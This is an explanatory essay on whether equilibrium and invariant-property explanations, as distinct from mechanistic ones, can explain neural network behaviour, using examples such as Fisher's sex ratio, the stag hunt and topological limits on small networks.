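# Equilibrium and invariant-property explanations of neural network behaviour, and how robust they are

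## What are equilibrium, invariant-property and mechanistic explanations?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers using examples, and the resulting network often works well even though nobody, including its developers, knows how.

A mechanistic explanation traces how the parts of a trained network produce its output. An equilibrium explanation ignores the parts and shows that training would have ended in the same state from many starting points and by many routes. An invariant-property explanation relies on a global feature that stays the same under a stated set of changes and so determines the outcome. The last two kinds can both be called "structural explanations".

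### How a network computes and how training changes it

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function (a common choice replaces negative totals with zero). A layer therefore turns its input x into h = φ(Wx + b), where W contains the weights, b contains the constants and φ is the nonlinear function. The numbers in h, called the layer's activations, become the next layer's input. The last layer gives the output, such as a score for each label in an image classifier or a probability for each possible next word or word-piece in a language model. The network's architecture is the number and kind of its layers and how they are connected.

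A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activations that encodes the input. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that machine-learning researchers often use "representation" loosely, for any intermediate pattern of activations, while philosophers reserve it for internal states whose function is to carry information about something outside the system.

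Training starts from random weights, because if every weight began at the same value, the units within a layer would receive identical adjustments and remain copies of one another. The network then processes training examples, and a formula called the loss measures how badly it does on them. A common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

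Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The procedure then moves all the weights a short way downhill:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, ∇L(w) for the slopes and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of examples. The optimizer is the rule that turns slopes into steps. Some optimizers, such as Adam, rescale the step separately for each weight. Theorists often study gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, because its smooth path is easier to analyse. Many developers also use weight decay, which discourages large weights either by adding a penalty to the loss or by shrinking the weights slightly at every update.

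A toy network with a single weight, w, and a loss of (w − 3)² illustrates all of this. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight that starts at 0 moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and on towards 3, because every step removes a fifth of the remaining distance. Starting at 10 or −50 also leads to 3. With a learning rate of 1.1, the same rule overshoots, so a weight that starts at 0 jumps to 6.6, then to −1.32, and moves further from 3 each time. If the learning rate is 0.1 again but the loss includes a weight-decay penalty of 0.5w², the resting point shifts from 3 to 2. Real networks can have billions of weights or more, and many settings of those weights can give a low loss, so it is much harder to work out where their training will end.

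### Taking the network apart

In the standard account from the philosophy of science, a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's component parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation that lets them produce the phenomenon (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). A clock is easy to explain this way because we can open it and watch the gears. A neural network is harder, even though we can read every weight. Millière and Buckner note that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single formula, but that this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context.

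The simplest experiment researchers use is ablation, in which they switch off a neuron or a group of neurons and see what the network can no longer do. A more delicate one is activation patching, which Millière and Buckner illustrate with prompts about capital cities. The researcher gives the model the words "The capital of France is", gets "Paris", and stores the activations. The prompt "The capital of Germany is" yields "Berlin". The researcher then runs the Germany prompt again, but replaces one component's activations with those stored from the France run. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, that component carries information that the model uses to pick the answer.

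The intervention matters because a network can contain information it doesn't use. A probe, which is a small, separate classifier trained to detect a property from the network's activations, may succeed even if the network never uses that property. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

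The work has found recognisable mechanisms, such as induction heads. These are components of language models that look back through the text for an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. After "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", they make "sat" more likely. Other mechanisms are harder to isolate, because a single neuron often helps encode several unrelated concepts and removing it disturbs all of them. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists treat the firing of a neuron as a simple step for some purposes and as a mechanism of ion channels for others, and different divisions of a network may likewise suit different aims.

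*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability more strictly, as a field that produces model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks.

"Model-level" means that the explanation concerns the network itself, not the larger software system around it, which includes prompting strategies, search tools and rules for choosing among outputs. "Ontic" means that the entities in the explanation are real. Their example of a failure is a pen that falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. The causes are in the right order, but the aether does not exist. "Causal-mechanistic" means that the explanation follows the process step by step from cause to effect without gaps. For example, a heated metal rod expands because its atoms vibrate harder and so sit further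 apart on average. Explaining the expansion by the law that all metals expand when heated leaves this process out. "Falsifiable" means, as usual, that some possible experiment could prove the explanation wrong. If a researcher claims that a certain component produces a behaviour, but removing the component leaves the behaviour unchanged, that is evidence against the claim.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a successful explanation should give the same outputs as the network, and its intermediate steps should match the network's activations layer by layer. Equilibrium and invariant-property explanations cannot meet that standard because they contain no intermediate steps to compare. They therefore fall outside mechanistic interpretability as defined here, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi say explicitly that work outside the definition can still be useful.

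### Fisher's sex ratio

The best-known equilibrium explanation comes from evolutionary biology. In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher explained why many species have about as many adult males as females. Sober's *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern* traces the equal-numbers version of this explanation back to Carl Düsing, who published it in 1884.

In a generation of 400 males and 600 females that together produce 1,200 offspring, each offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has 1,200/400 = 3 offspring and the average female has 1,200/600 = 2. Among the parents of this generation, a pair with ten sons can therefore expect 30 grandchildren, a pair with ten daughters 20, and a pair with the population's own mix of four sons and six daughters 24. If the tendency to have sons is inherited, it will spread, and the share of males will rise. With 500 males and 500 females,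 and still 1,200 offspring, each child of either sex brings 2.4 grandchildren on average, so a family of ten can expect 24 whatever its mix, and having sons is no longer an advantage. If males become the majority, daughters bring more grandchildren than sons, so the tendency to have daughters spreads and the ratio moves back towards equality.

The argument doesn't depend on monogamy. If 100 of the 400 males father all 1,200 offspring, they have 12 each and the other 300 have none, but the male average is still 3. In Fisher's version, unlike Düsing's, the total resources parents put into each sex come out equal. If raising a son takes twice the resources of raising a daughter, the population should settle at two daughters for every son.

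Fisher's sex-ratio argument leaves out the population's history, including what the ratio was a century ago, which pairs had sons, and which births moved the population towards equality. Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, restates its content as a set of conditionals: for each year in the sufficiently distant past, if the population had then contained both males and females, the ratio would still be 1:1 today. Fisher's argument was the main example in Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983), which held that such an explanation works "regardless of which of a variety of causal scenarios actually transpired". Philosophers still dispute whether this makes equilibrium explanations non-causal.

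*Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives a smaller-scale example, coffee that is at room temperature because it has stood in an office for hours. The explanation depends on both the room's temperature, which sets the resting point, and the hours of standing, which let the coffee reach it. The hours are easy to forget. The toy weight above has its resting point at 3 but is only at 1.08 after two steps, so it would be wrong to explain its value then by citing the resting point.

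### Snapping a chocolate bar

An invariant-property explanation instead relies on a quantity that stays the same throughout a process. For example, breaking a chocolate bar of 24 squares into single squares, one piece at a time along its grooves, always takes 23 snaps, whatever the order. Each snap turns one piece into two, so the number of pieces minus the number of snaps stays at 1. When there are 24 pieces, there must have been 23 snaps.

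The explanation does more than restate the result, because it supports claims about what would have happened otherwise. For example, a bar of 30 squares would have needed 29 snaps. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence, meaning that the outcome would have been different if the explaining property had been different. The explanation no longer applies if someone stacks two pieces and snaps both at once, because the difference between pieces and snaps then doesn't stay at 1.

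An invariant differs from an equilibrium in that no pressure restores it after a disturbance. Selection restores an even sex ratio that has been disturbed, but if somebody drops an extra piece of chocolate on the table halfway through, pieces minus snaps rises to 2 and stays there. For neural networks, candidate invariants include quantities that training conserves and topological features of the data, such as the number of separate clumps it forms.

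### Four things one might want explained

People who ask "Why does the network do that?" can want quite different kinds of information. The sex ratio is a useful example for distinguishing them. The network column uses neural collapse, in which a classifier's last-layer activations gather into one tight cluster per class, with the clusters evenly spread.

| What needs explaining | Sex ratio | Neural network |
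|---|---|---|
| Why things of this kind have the structure | Why do so many species have even sex ratios? | Why do classifiers tend to form evenly spread clusters? |
| Why this one has it | Why does this population have an even ratio? | Why did this classifier form them? |
| Why this particular result occurred | Why is this child a girl? | Why did it label this photograph "cat"? |
| Why the state persists | Why does the ratio stay even? | Why are the clusters still there after more training? |

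Fisher's argument works best for whole groups of species. To apply it to one population, a biologist must also assume that the population mates at random, that its families differ in their mix of sons and daughters, and that enough generations have passed to reach equilibrium. The argument does not explain why a particular child is a girl.

Sober finds these questions already mixed together in the eighteenth century. John Arbuthnot thought that 82 years of London christening records, which showed more boys than girls every year, were evidence of divine design. Nicolas Bernoulli replied that the figures were what one should expect if each birth had an 18/35 chance of being a boy. That probability explains the pattern of births, but not why the probability itself is so close to one half. Biologists now call Bernoulli's kind of explanation proximate and the evolutionary kind ultimate.

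The same division applies to neural networks. A proof that every classifier of a certain type ends up with evenly spread clusters will not explain why one of them labelled a particular blurred photograph "cat", though patching experiments might. But a complete circuit diagram of one network gives no reason to expect the same circuit in another.

An equilibrium explains a state's persistence only while the pressure that restores the state is still acting. If the toy weight is moved from 3 to 4, further training brings it back to 3, but if the loss is changed to (w − 5)², training moves the weight to 5 and keeps it there. Once training stops, the weights stay where they are because nothing is changing them, whether or not they are at an equilibrium.

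### Two senses of "robust"

People who call an equilibrium explanation robust may mean that the outcome is insensitive to where the system started. This insensitivity is part of what the explanation claims, and it comes in degrees. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*, following Sober, calls an equilibrium stable if the system returns to it after a disturbance, global if the system reaches it from any starting point, and local if the system reaches it from only some. Even the sex-ratio equilibrium has exceptions, since a population that is all male or all female cannot return to it.

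They may also mean that the explanation still holds when background conditions change, which insensitivity to starting points does not guarantee. Fisher's argument assumes random mating in a large population. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton described a parasitic wasp for which that assumption fails. A single fertilised female lays her eggs in a host, and her offspring mate with one another before the daughters fly off. Because her sons compete only with their brothers, she has the most grandchildren when she produces just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. If every female lays ten eggs, a mother with five sons and five daughters has 50 grandchildren, while a mother with one son and nine daughters has 90. As more females share a host, Hamilton's prediction moves back towards Fisher's.

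An outcome can also persist after its explanation stops applying. If families did not differ in their tendency to have sons, selection could not act on the sex ratio. A population with an even sex ratio might well keep it, but Fisher's argument would no longer explain why.

The set of changes under which an explanation continues to hold is its range, and one has to check the range one change at a time. The toy weight reaches 3 from any start, fails to settle if the learning rate is too large, and settles somewhere else under weight decay. For real networks, the changes (or perturbations) that matter most are these:

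- the data: different examples, wrong labels, classes of unequal size, or another task
- the architecture: more layers, wider layers, or a different nonlinear function
- the optimizer: its type, learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and the step from idealised gradient flow to real, finite updates
- the starting weights: a new random draw, or the same draw on a larger or smaller scale
- the length of training: stopping early, or carrying on long after the network fits its examples
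- later use: further training on new material (fine-tuning), deleting some of the weights, or inputs unlike anything in the training data

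## Does showing that an outcome was bound to happen explain it?

Fisher's sex-ratio argument doesn't include any event that made a particular population's ratio even. Philosophers disagree about whether it can still explain the ratio, and most of the disagreement is about causes.

### Sober's case against the causal view

On David Lewis's causal view, "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". Wesley Salmon had a stricter standard. He thought an explanation should describe some of the processes that brought the event about and how they interacted. A fire inspector who reports that a candle fell on a curtain meets this standard. Pendergraft notes that people who accept it often also accept that an explanation gets better as it supplies more causal detail.

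Sober argued in 1983 that Fisher's explanation doesn't fit this view. A causal explanation of today's ratio would describe an earlier state of the population and the forces that changed it, and Fisher describes no earlier state. Sober argued that listing every history Fisher's argument allows wouldn't solve this. Perhaps males were 40% of the population in the year 1000 and selection raised their share, or perhaps they were 55% and selection lowered it, but a list of such alternatives may not identify the cause. A detective who proves that the butler, the cook or the gardener did it has not identified the murderer. Since Fisher's argument does explain the even ratio, Sober concluded that some explanations are not causal.

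The argument is strongest when a system reaches its equilibrium from almost any starting point. If only some starting points lead there, the explanation has to include more about where the system began. If only one does, the explanation has to specify it, and Sober's contrast with causal explanation disappears.

### Finding the causes anyway

Skow agrees that Fisher's argument is valuable but denies that it gives the reasons for the even ratio. In his theory, the reasons why an event happened are its causes, and a different sort of fact explains why those causes count as reasons. Suppose Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches the rock. The window is intact because Joan caught the rock. Her catch counts as a reason only because Jill threw the rock, but nobody would say that the window is intact because Jill threw it.

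Skow thinks that laws of nature are like Jill's throw. A rock hits the ground at 4.4 metres per second because somebody dropped it from a height of one metre. The law s = √(2dg), which relates speed s to height d and gravitational acceleration g, is the reason why the height matters. Similarly, today's sex ratio is even because the population was never all male or all female, and Fisher's argument shows why such a weak condition was enough. People who ask why the ratio is even welcome the argument, but Skow points out that a good response to a question need not answer it. If Sally asks whether Caleb is coming to the party, "He's sick" is a good response because it answers her obvious next question.

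This reply works only if the fact that the population was never all male or all female can be a cause. Sober assumed that the possible causes were exact sex ratios at particular dates. Skow finds those too specific, which seems right, since a population with 43% males in the year 1000 would have ended up with the same sex ratio as one with 44%. His argument about laws is weaker. He admits that he has no direct argument that a law is never a reason for the event itself, and he leaves it to his opponents to show that a law can be one.

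Pendergraft concedes that Fisher's argument fails Salmon's standard, but he argues that it can leave out where the population started, though not which forces acted on it. Without the forces, all that would remain is that the population somehow reaches an even ratio. He compares this to explaining the state of a gas by saying that its molecules collide and somehow produce that state. He therefore replaces Salmon's standard with a looser one, that an explanation must give information about the causal factors that influenced whether the event occurred. He also drops the idea that more causal detail is always better.

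In an example from the philosopher Michael Strevens, someone releases a ball on the lip of a basin and it comes to rest at the bottom. Strevens holds that the equilibrium explanation describes the ball's actual path, but so abstractly that it also fits every other path the ball could have taken to the bottom. By this standard nearly any account of how a system moves counts as causal, so the disagreement with Elliott Sober, who holds that equilibrium explanations are not causal, is partly about what "causal" means. Still, it is not enough to say that a system "somehow" reaches its equilibrium. "Training finds a good solution" has the same flaw until somebody names the pressure that pushes the weights there.

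In "Explaining with Equilibria" (2007), Jaakko Kuorikoski argues that the causes are whatever fixes the position of the equilibrium. In his view, an equilibrium model explains why the equilibrium has its features by showing how they depend on the structure of the system. For example, the temperature of an office explains why old coffee left there is at 20 degrees and not 25, because a warmer office would have meant warmer coffee, but it doesn't explain when the coffee reached 20 degrees.

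### Models that get the causes wrong

These replies all assume that an equilibrium model describes the causes correctly, if abstractly. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that many of the best equilibrium models don't. He examines optimality models, in which a biologist lists the options open to an organism, decides what natural selection should maximise, and works out which option maximises it.

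One of his examples is G. A. Parker's work on dung flies, which mate for 36 minutes on average. Females mate with several males, and the second male fertilises about 80% of the eggs, so a male guards his mate afterwards before he looks for another. Searching and guarding take 156 minutes on average. Longer mating fertilises more eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. If c minutes of mating fertilise a share f(c) of the eggs, the best c is the one that maximises

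f(c) / (156 + c)

With the curve that Parker measured, the best time is 41 minutes.

To explain the flies' behaviour, a biologist must add that selection brought them to or near this optimum. The model ensures this by assuming that mating times are inherited perfectly, that selection pressures never change, and that the population is infinite, so chance has no effect. No real fly population meets these conditions. Rice argues that these assumptions matter because the prediction doesn't follow without them.

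Rice also denies that the explanatory features are causes. A minute of mating is a minute not spent searching, but this trade-off doesn't act on anything, and it is not an event that happened before the flies evolved their habits. He adds that it is hard to imagine intervening on it separately from everything else. This last argument seems weaker. Nobody can make a fly use the same minute for both mating and searching, but an experimenter could make females easier to find. Suppose that f(c) = 1 − e^(−0.0635c), a made-up curve that puts the optimum at 41 minutes. If searching and guarding took 78 minutes instead of 156, the optimum would fall to about 33. On Kuorikoski's approach, that is enough to make the search time a cause.

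Rice is more persuasive about generality. If the question is why so many species have even sex ratios despite different genetics and histories, the details of any one population obscure the answer. But Angela Potochnik's *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* includes equilibrium explanations in a broadly causal account, so the value of generality doesn't show that they are non-causal.

Parker's idealised model can't explain the five-minute gap between 41 and 36. The gap could be due to chance, a constraint that Parker missed, or flies that have not yet reached the optimum. Theorists of neural networks face the same problem when they prove something about gradient flow and then apply the result to a real training run.

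### When there are several equilibria

In Fisher's model, selection can take the population to only one equilibrium. Ashton Sperry, a philosopher who works on game theory, argues that examples like this have made equilibrium explanations look less causal than they are. People call them non-causal, he says, for two reasons. First, if a system ends up in the same state wherever it starts, changing the starting point doesn't change the outcome, so the starting point doesn't look like a cause. Second, any causes that do turn up seem to matter only because of a deeper structure, so one might as well describe the structure and leave them out. Sperry replies that neither reason holds for a system with several competing equilibria.

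In the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, the outcome depends on how many people hunt stags at the start. Two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, worth 3 to each. A hunter who goes after hares gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who goes after a stag alone gets nothing. In a large population that pairs off at random, if a share p of people hunt stags, hunting stags earns 3p on average, which is more than 2 when p is above two thirds. A population that starts with 70% stag hunters therefore moves towards everyone hunting stags, while one that starts with 60% moves towards everyone hunting hares.

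Suppose that everyone now hunts hares. Saying that this is an equilibrium doesn't explain it, because everyone hunting stags is an equilibrium too. The explanation must also include the fact that too few people hunted stags at the beginning. If somebody had persuaded another tenth of the population to hunt stags, raising the share from 60% to 70%, everyone would have ended up hunting stags. Changing the starting point would have changed the outcome, so the starting point is a cause by the same standard that seemed to rule it out. It is also relevant, because the structure of the game alone leaves both outcomes open.

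The process by which people change their behaviour can matter as much as where they start. The set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction. In *Basins of Attraction*, Golman and Page (2009) compared two rules for how behaviour changes. Under the first, people switch to whatever is currently the best reply to everyone else. Under the second, options spread according to how well they are doing. In symmetric games with two options, such as this stag hunt, the basins are the same under both rules. But they also constructed games with three options in which the basins under the two rules barely overlap, so the rules lead to different equilibria from almost every starting point.

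A small invented game shows how this can happen. Each row gives what a player of that option earns against each opponent.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 11 | 0 | 20 |

Suppose 95% of people start with A, 4% with B and 1% with C. Option C earns the most, 10.65 on average against 10.3 for B, so people who choose the best reply switch to C, and the population ends there. Suppose instead that each option spreads in proportion to its earnings and to the number of people already using it. After one round, about 29% use B and only 7% use C, because B started with more users. B then earns about 12.1 and C only 8.5, and B takes over. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* reports an equally sharp difference for stag hunts with more than two options. As the stakes grow without limit, cultural learning always reaches an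 efficient equilibrium, while learning based on beliefs about the other players never does.

A neural network's loss usually has many minima, so showing that training must reach a minimum doesn't explain why it reached a particular one. For example, with a single weight w, the loss (w² − 1)² is zero at both w = 1 and w = −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight that starts at 0.5 or 2 ends at 1, while one that starts at −0.5 ends at −1. But with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step from 2 overshoots to −0.4, and training then settles at −1. To explain why the weight is at −1, we need to know where it started and how large the steps were.

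Some differences between minima in a real network don't matter. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the output for any input. Other minima fit the training examples equally well but treat new examples differently. So if someone asks why a network treats a new example as it does, answering that training reached a minimum is as unhelpful as answering that hunting hares is an equilibrium.

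The simpler kind of explanation can still work if it covers only some features of the trained network. A theorist may be able to show that all the minima training is likely to reach share a feature, such as the evenly spread clusters of neural collapse. The starting weights are then not needed to explain that feature, although they may still be needed to explain everything else about the network. Even when there seems to be only one equilibrium, the theorist has to show that the feature does not depend on the starting weights, over a definite range of those weights and of training methods.

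### Explaining by shape and by constraint

Some structural explanations don't involve a system settling down at all. Kostić, in *Topological Explanations*, sets out when the pattern of connections in a network of any kind, such as a food web or a group of friends, explains something about it. In his schema, the fact that a has a topological property F explains why b has an empirical property G (a and b are often the same thing) if and only if four conditions hold:

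1. a has the property F.
2. b has the property G.
3. If a had had a different topological property, b would have had a different empirical property.
4. The fact that a has F answers the question about G that somebody is asking.

His example is an infection that spreads quickly because the population is a small-world network, meaning that people's contacts tend to know one another but short chains still link almost everybody. In a ring of 1,000 people, each in contact with the five nearest on either side, an infection that passes to all of a person's contacts in each round takes 100 rounds to reach the far side. Adding a few long-distance contacts greatly reduces that number.

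Kostić claims that the infection would have spread more slowly if the network had been regular, like the ring, or random. He is right about the ring, but the claim about random networks is doubtful. If each of those 1,000 people had ten randomly chosen contacts, a typical chain between two people would be only about three steps long. The short chains therefore seem to explain the speed better than the small-world pattern does. Applying the third condition exposed this problem.

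Kostić thinks we should apply that condition by imagining changes to the system rather than to the mathematics. He criticises Philippe Huneman's account of why ecosystems survive random extinctions because it depends on what would have happened if a theorem about small-world networks had been false. It is hard to make sense of that supposition, and much easier to ask what would have happened if the species had eaten one another in a different pattern.

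The fourth condition matters because closely related questions can need different answers. *General theory of topological explanations and explanatory asymmetry* (Kostić, 2020) uses the brain as an example. A property of the brain's whole network explains why it can move between mental states at all, while local connections explain why a particular transition takes little energy.

The same paper discusses an old problem about the direction of explanation. One can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the sun's position, or calculate the height from the shadow, but only the first calculation is explanatory. Kostić hopes to get the direction from counterfactual dependence, without mentioning causes, though he reports Marc Lange's objection that dependence alone is not enough. Equations about trained networks raise the same problem, since one can solve them in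 either direction.

Lange's account of non-causal explanation relies on necessity. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, considers a person who tries to cross each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once and fails. A walker who enters a piece of land must leave it by another bridge, except at the start and end of the walk, so the walk is possible only if at most two pieces of land have an odd number of bridges, and Königsberg had four. No route could have worked, even under different laws of physics. Lange calls this explanation by constraint, meaning that the explaining fact limits what any possible causes could do. Philosophers had found nearly all their examples of such constraints in physics, and Lange (2024), in *Explanations by Constraint*, looks for others outside it.

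The walker's failure still depended on the layout of the bridges, which could have been different. An eighth bridge between any two of the four pieces of land would have made the walk possible. Skow therefore treats the layout as the cause, and the theorem as the reason the layout mattered.

We also need to distinguish constraints from coincidences, as Lange (2011) does for physics in *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*. If gravity, electrical forces and every other force each just happen to conserve energy, the conservation law is a coincidence, and a physicist can't use it to explain a result without describing how the forces work. The law is a constraint if any possible force would have to conserve energy, and a physicist can then explain the result without those details.

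A quantity that stays fixed while a network trains raises the same question. It may stay fixed for any training data because of how the layers fit together, or it may only have stayed fixed in the twenty measured runs. Even in the first case, it is a weaker constraint than Lange's, because an engineer can choose a different architecture.

### Woodward's sense of "invariant"

Woodward, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, uses "invariant" in a different sense, to describe generalisations such as "heavier weights stretch this spring further". For Woodward, an invariant generalisation must relate changes in one thing to changes in another, and must still hold when someone intervenes to make such a change. The intervention only has to be possible in principle. Invariance comes in degrees. For example, the rule about the spring holds for small weights but fails once a heavy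 one has pulled the spring out of shape.

The chocolate bar has both kinds of invariance. The number of pieces minus the number of snaps is an invariant property, because it stays fixed as the bar is broken. Woodward's invariance is about how far a rule continues to hold when other things change. The rule that the number of snaps is one less than the number of squares is invariant in this sense, because it remains true for a bar of a different size.

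A rule can also be perfectly reliable without explaining anything. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because men don't become pregnant without them either. Similarly, finding a certain geometry in every network that shows some behaviour isn't enough to show that changing the geometry would change the behaviour.

### Four tests

Philosophers have not settled whether equilibrium explanations are causal. But Sober, his critics and the others largely agree about what can go wrong with one, and their arguments suggest four questions to ask of any structural explanation:

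1. Would the behaviour have been different if the explaining property had been different?
2. Does the real system reach the equilibrium or, in the case of an invariant property, does the property really stay the same?
3. Over what range of changes does the claim hold?
4. Does it answer the question that was asked?

The sex ratio shows how they work. Eric Charnov's generalisation of Fisher's model, which Rice discusses, gives the share of males at equilibrium as

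r = C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

where C₁ is the cost of raising a son and C₂ the cost of raising a daughter. When the costs are equal, r is one half. If a son costs twice as much, r is 1/(2 + 1), or one third, which means one son for every two daughters. To see why, take a population of 400 males and 800 females who have 2,400 offspring. The average male has six and the average female three. A family that can afford six sons or twelve daughters can expect 36 grandchildren either way, so selection favours neither.

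The equilibrium therefore depends on the relative cost of sons and daughters, though not on monogamy.

A real population may not have reached the equilibrium. Suppose that sons began to take twice the resources of daughters only last year, and that the population still has 600 males and 600 females. With 2,400 offspring, males and females both average four, so six sons bring 24 grandchildren, while twelve daughters, raised with the same resources, bring 48. Selection now favours daughters, but the ratio will take generations to move. Until the population reaches the equilibrium, the formula correctly gives the equilibrium ratio but does not explain the ratio that a biologist would observe.

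The formula holds whatever resources a son and a daughter each take to raise, but it assumes that each additional son takes as much as the one before. If brothers could share a nest, so that a second son took less than the first, a biologist would have to work out the equilibrium again. The formula also doesn't apply to Hamilton's wasps, because brothers compete with one another for mates.

The resources needed to raise each sex explain why a population at equilibrium has one son for every two daughters rather than equal numbers. Finding out how long the population took to reach that ratio requires knowing its history.

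## Can the shape of a network or its data explain what it does?

Philosophers have only recently begun to apply non-causal explanation to neural networks. Some turned to it because they thought causal explanation of a large network was hopeless. Others don't think a trained network contains causes.

### Giving up on causes

On Woodward's account of causation, one thing causes another if a "surgical" intervention on the first, one that affects the second by no other route, changes the second. Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nobody can intervene surgically on a deep network, because it has so many interconnected units that the value of one can't be separated from the values of the rest. He applies this to attention, a part of some networks that gives each word of the input a weight. Researchers had hoped that the words with the highest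 weights would explain the output. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace cast doubt on this by showing that, in networks that rated film reviews, they could move the weight from a word like "waste" to a word like "was" without changing the rating. Grimsley agrees that attention doesn't explain the output, but on the grounds that no experiment on a deep network can reveal a pattern of counterfactual dependence.

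That seems too strong. A researcher can set any activation to any value while keeping the input and all the weights fixed. Activations further along will change as a result, but Woodward's account allows an intervention to have such effects. Activation patching, as in the example with Paris and Berlin, works this way. A complete causal account would be unreadable because there are so many units, but researchers can still find out what one component does.

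Grimsley finds non-causal accounts more promising but thinks the existing ones don't yet succeed. A mathematical explanation of a classifier covers the calculation, but someone who asks how a network tells strawberries from bananas is also asking about the fruit. That question is fair, and an explanation can answer it only by including some property of the data.

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, looks beyond causes for a different reason. A trained network is a function from inputs to outputs, and the same function can run on a phone or in a data centre. He concludes that the network is an abstract mathematical object, and that causes are involved only in the chips that carry out the calculation. The network's behaviour can still depend counterfactually on, for example, its training data. Some face-recognition systems were much less accurate on darker-skinned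 faces because their training data consisted mainly of lighter-skinned ones, and a more representative dataset reduced the gap.

Buijsman then addresses the flagpole problem. Software tools can calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a different output, such as the extra income that would get a refused loan approved, so one can reason from output to input as well as from input to output. He bases the direction of explanation on the order of execution, since any machine that runs the program needs the input before it can calculate the output.

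This solution doesn't work for constraints of Lange's kind, because a theorem has no earlier and later steps. One of Buijsman's examples concerns fairness between two groups. Suppose that a share p of a group has a disease, and that a test flags a share t of the people who have it and a share f of those who don't. The share of the whole group that it flags is

pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f)

Suppose half of one group and a fifth of the other have the disease. A test that flags 80% of people with the disease (t = 0.8) and 10% of people without it (f = 0.1) in both groups will flag 45% of the first group and 24% of the second. A test with the same t and f in both groups can flag equal shares only if the disease is equally common in both, or if t equals f, which would make the test useless. No architecture or training method can change this. Buijsman accepts that the direction of such explanations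 must come from somewhere else.

Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, starts from an early theory of Salmon's, in which explaining an outcome means dividing the cases into groups so that no further relevant factor changes the outcome's probability within a group. Räz proves that this is equivalent to finding a minimal sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant in the data and as little else as possible. When judging whether a coin is biased, for example, the number of heads in 100 tosses is such a summary, because the order of the heads doesn't matter. According to the information bottleneck theory, deep networks do something similar, keeping what helps to predict the label and discarding the rest. Räz calls this kind of explanation "general, mathematical, and subcausal".

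Buijsman uses the same theory to explain why networks with a huge number of weights don't simply memorise their examples. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby observed in 2017 that networks first stored more and more information about their inputs and later compressed it. If compression is the explanation, networks that don't compress should do worse on new examples. But Andrew Saxe and colleagues reported in 2018 that some networks do well on new examples without a compression phase, so the theory applies to fewer networks than it first seemed to.

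In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez doubts that the standard theories of scientific explanation fit deep networks. He is replying to philosophers who proposed to derive a network's output from a list of its weights, treated as a law of nature. He objects that the list only states particular facts about one artefact. He is right about the list, but his objection doesn't affect claims that hold for every possible setting of the weights.

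### A network that has to fail

Topology is the study of properties that survive stretching and bending but not tearing or gluing, such as the number of pieces a shape has. The word also refers to the pattern of connections in a network. In *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, Rabiza (2026) argues that both kinds of property can explain what neural networks do. His simplest example comes from *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), a blog post by the researcher Chris Olah.

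The data are single numbers. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B covers two ranges, −1 to −2/3 and 2/3 to 1. The network can have any number of layers, but each layer has only one unit. Each unit is monotone, meaning that as its input rises, its output either never falls or never rises. A threshold on the final output puts higher values in one class and lower values in the other.

This network must misclassify some of the data. A chain of monotone functions is itself monotone, so the output for 0 can't lie outside the range between the outputs for −0.8 and 0.8. Any threshold that puts −0.8 and 0.8 on the same side therefore puts 0 there too, although 0 belongs to A and the other two belong to B. Adding layers doesn't help because the longer chain is still monotone, and more training doesn't help because the argument holds for all weights.

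If a layer has two units, a solution exists. One unit switches on when x is above −1/2 and the other when x is above 1/2. For class A only the first is on, and for class B either both are on or neither is. Subtracting the second unit's output from the first's gives about 1 for A and about 0 for B.

Rabiza fits the example into Kostić's schema by saying that the network fails because it has one hidden unit, and that it would classify the data accurately if it had two or more. The second claim is too strong. One unit does guarantee failure, but adding another helps only if training finds the right weights. If both units ended up switching on sharply at 1/2, the network would still be unable to distinguish −0.8 from 0.

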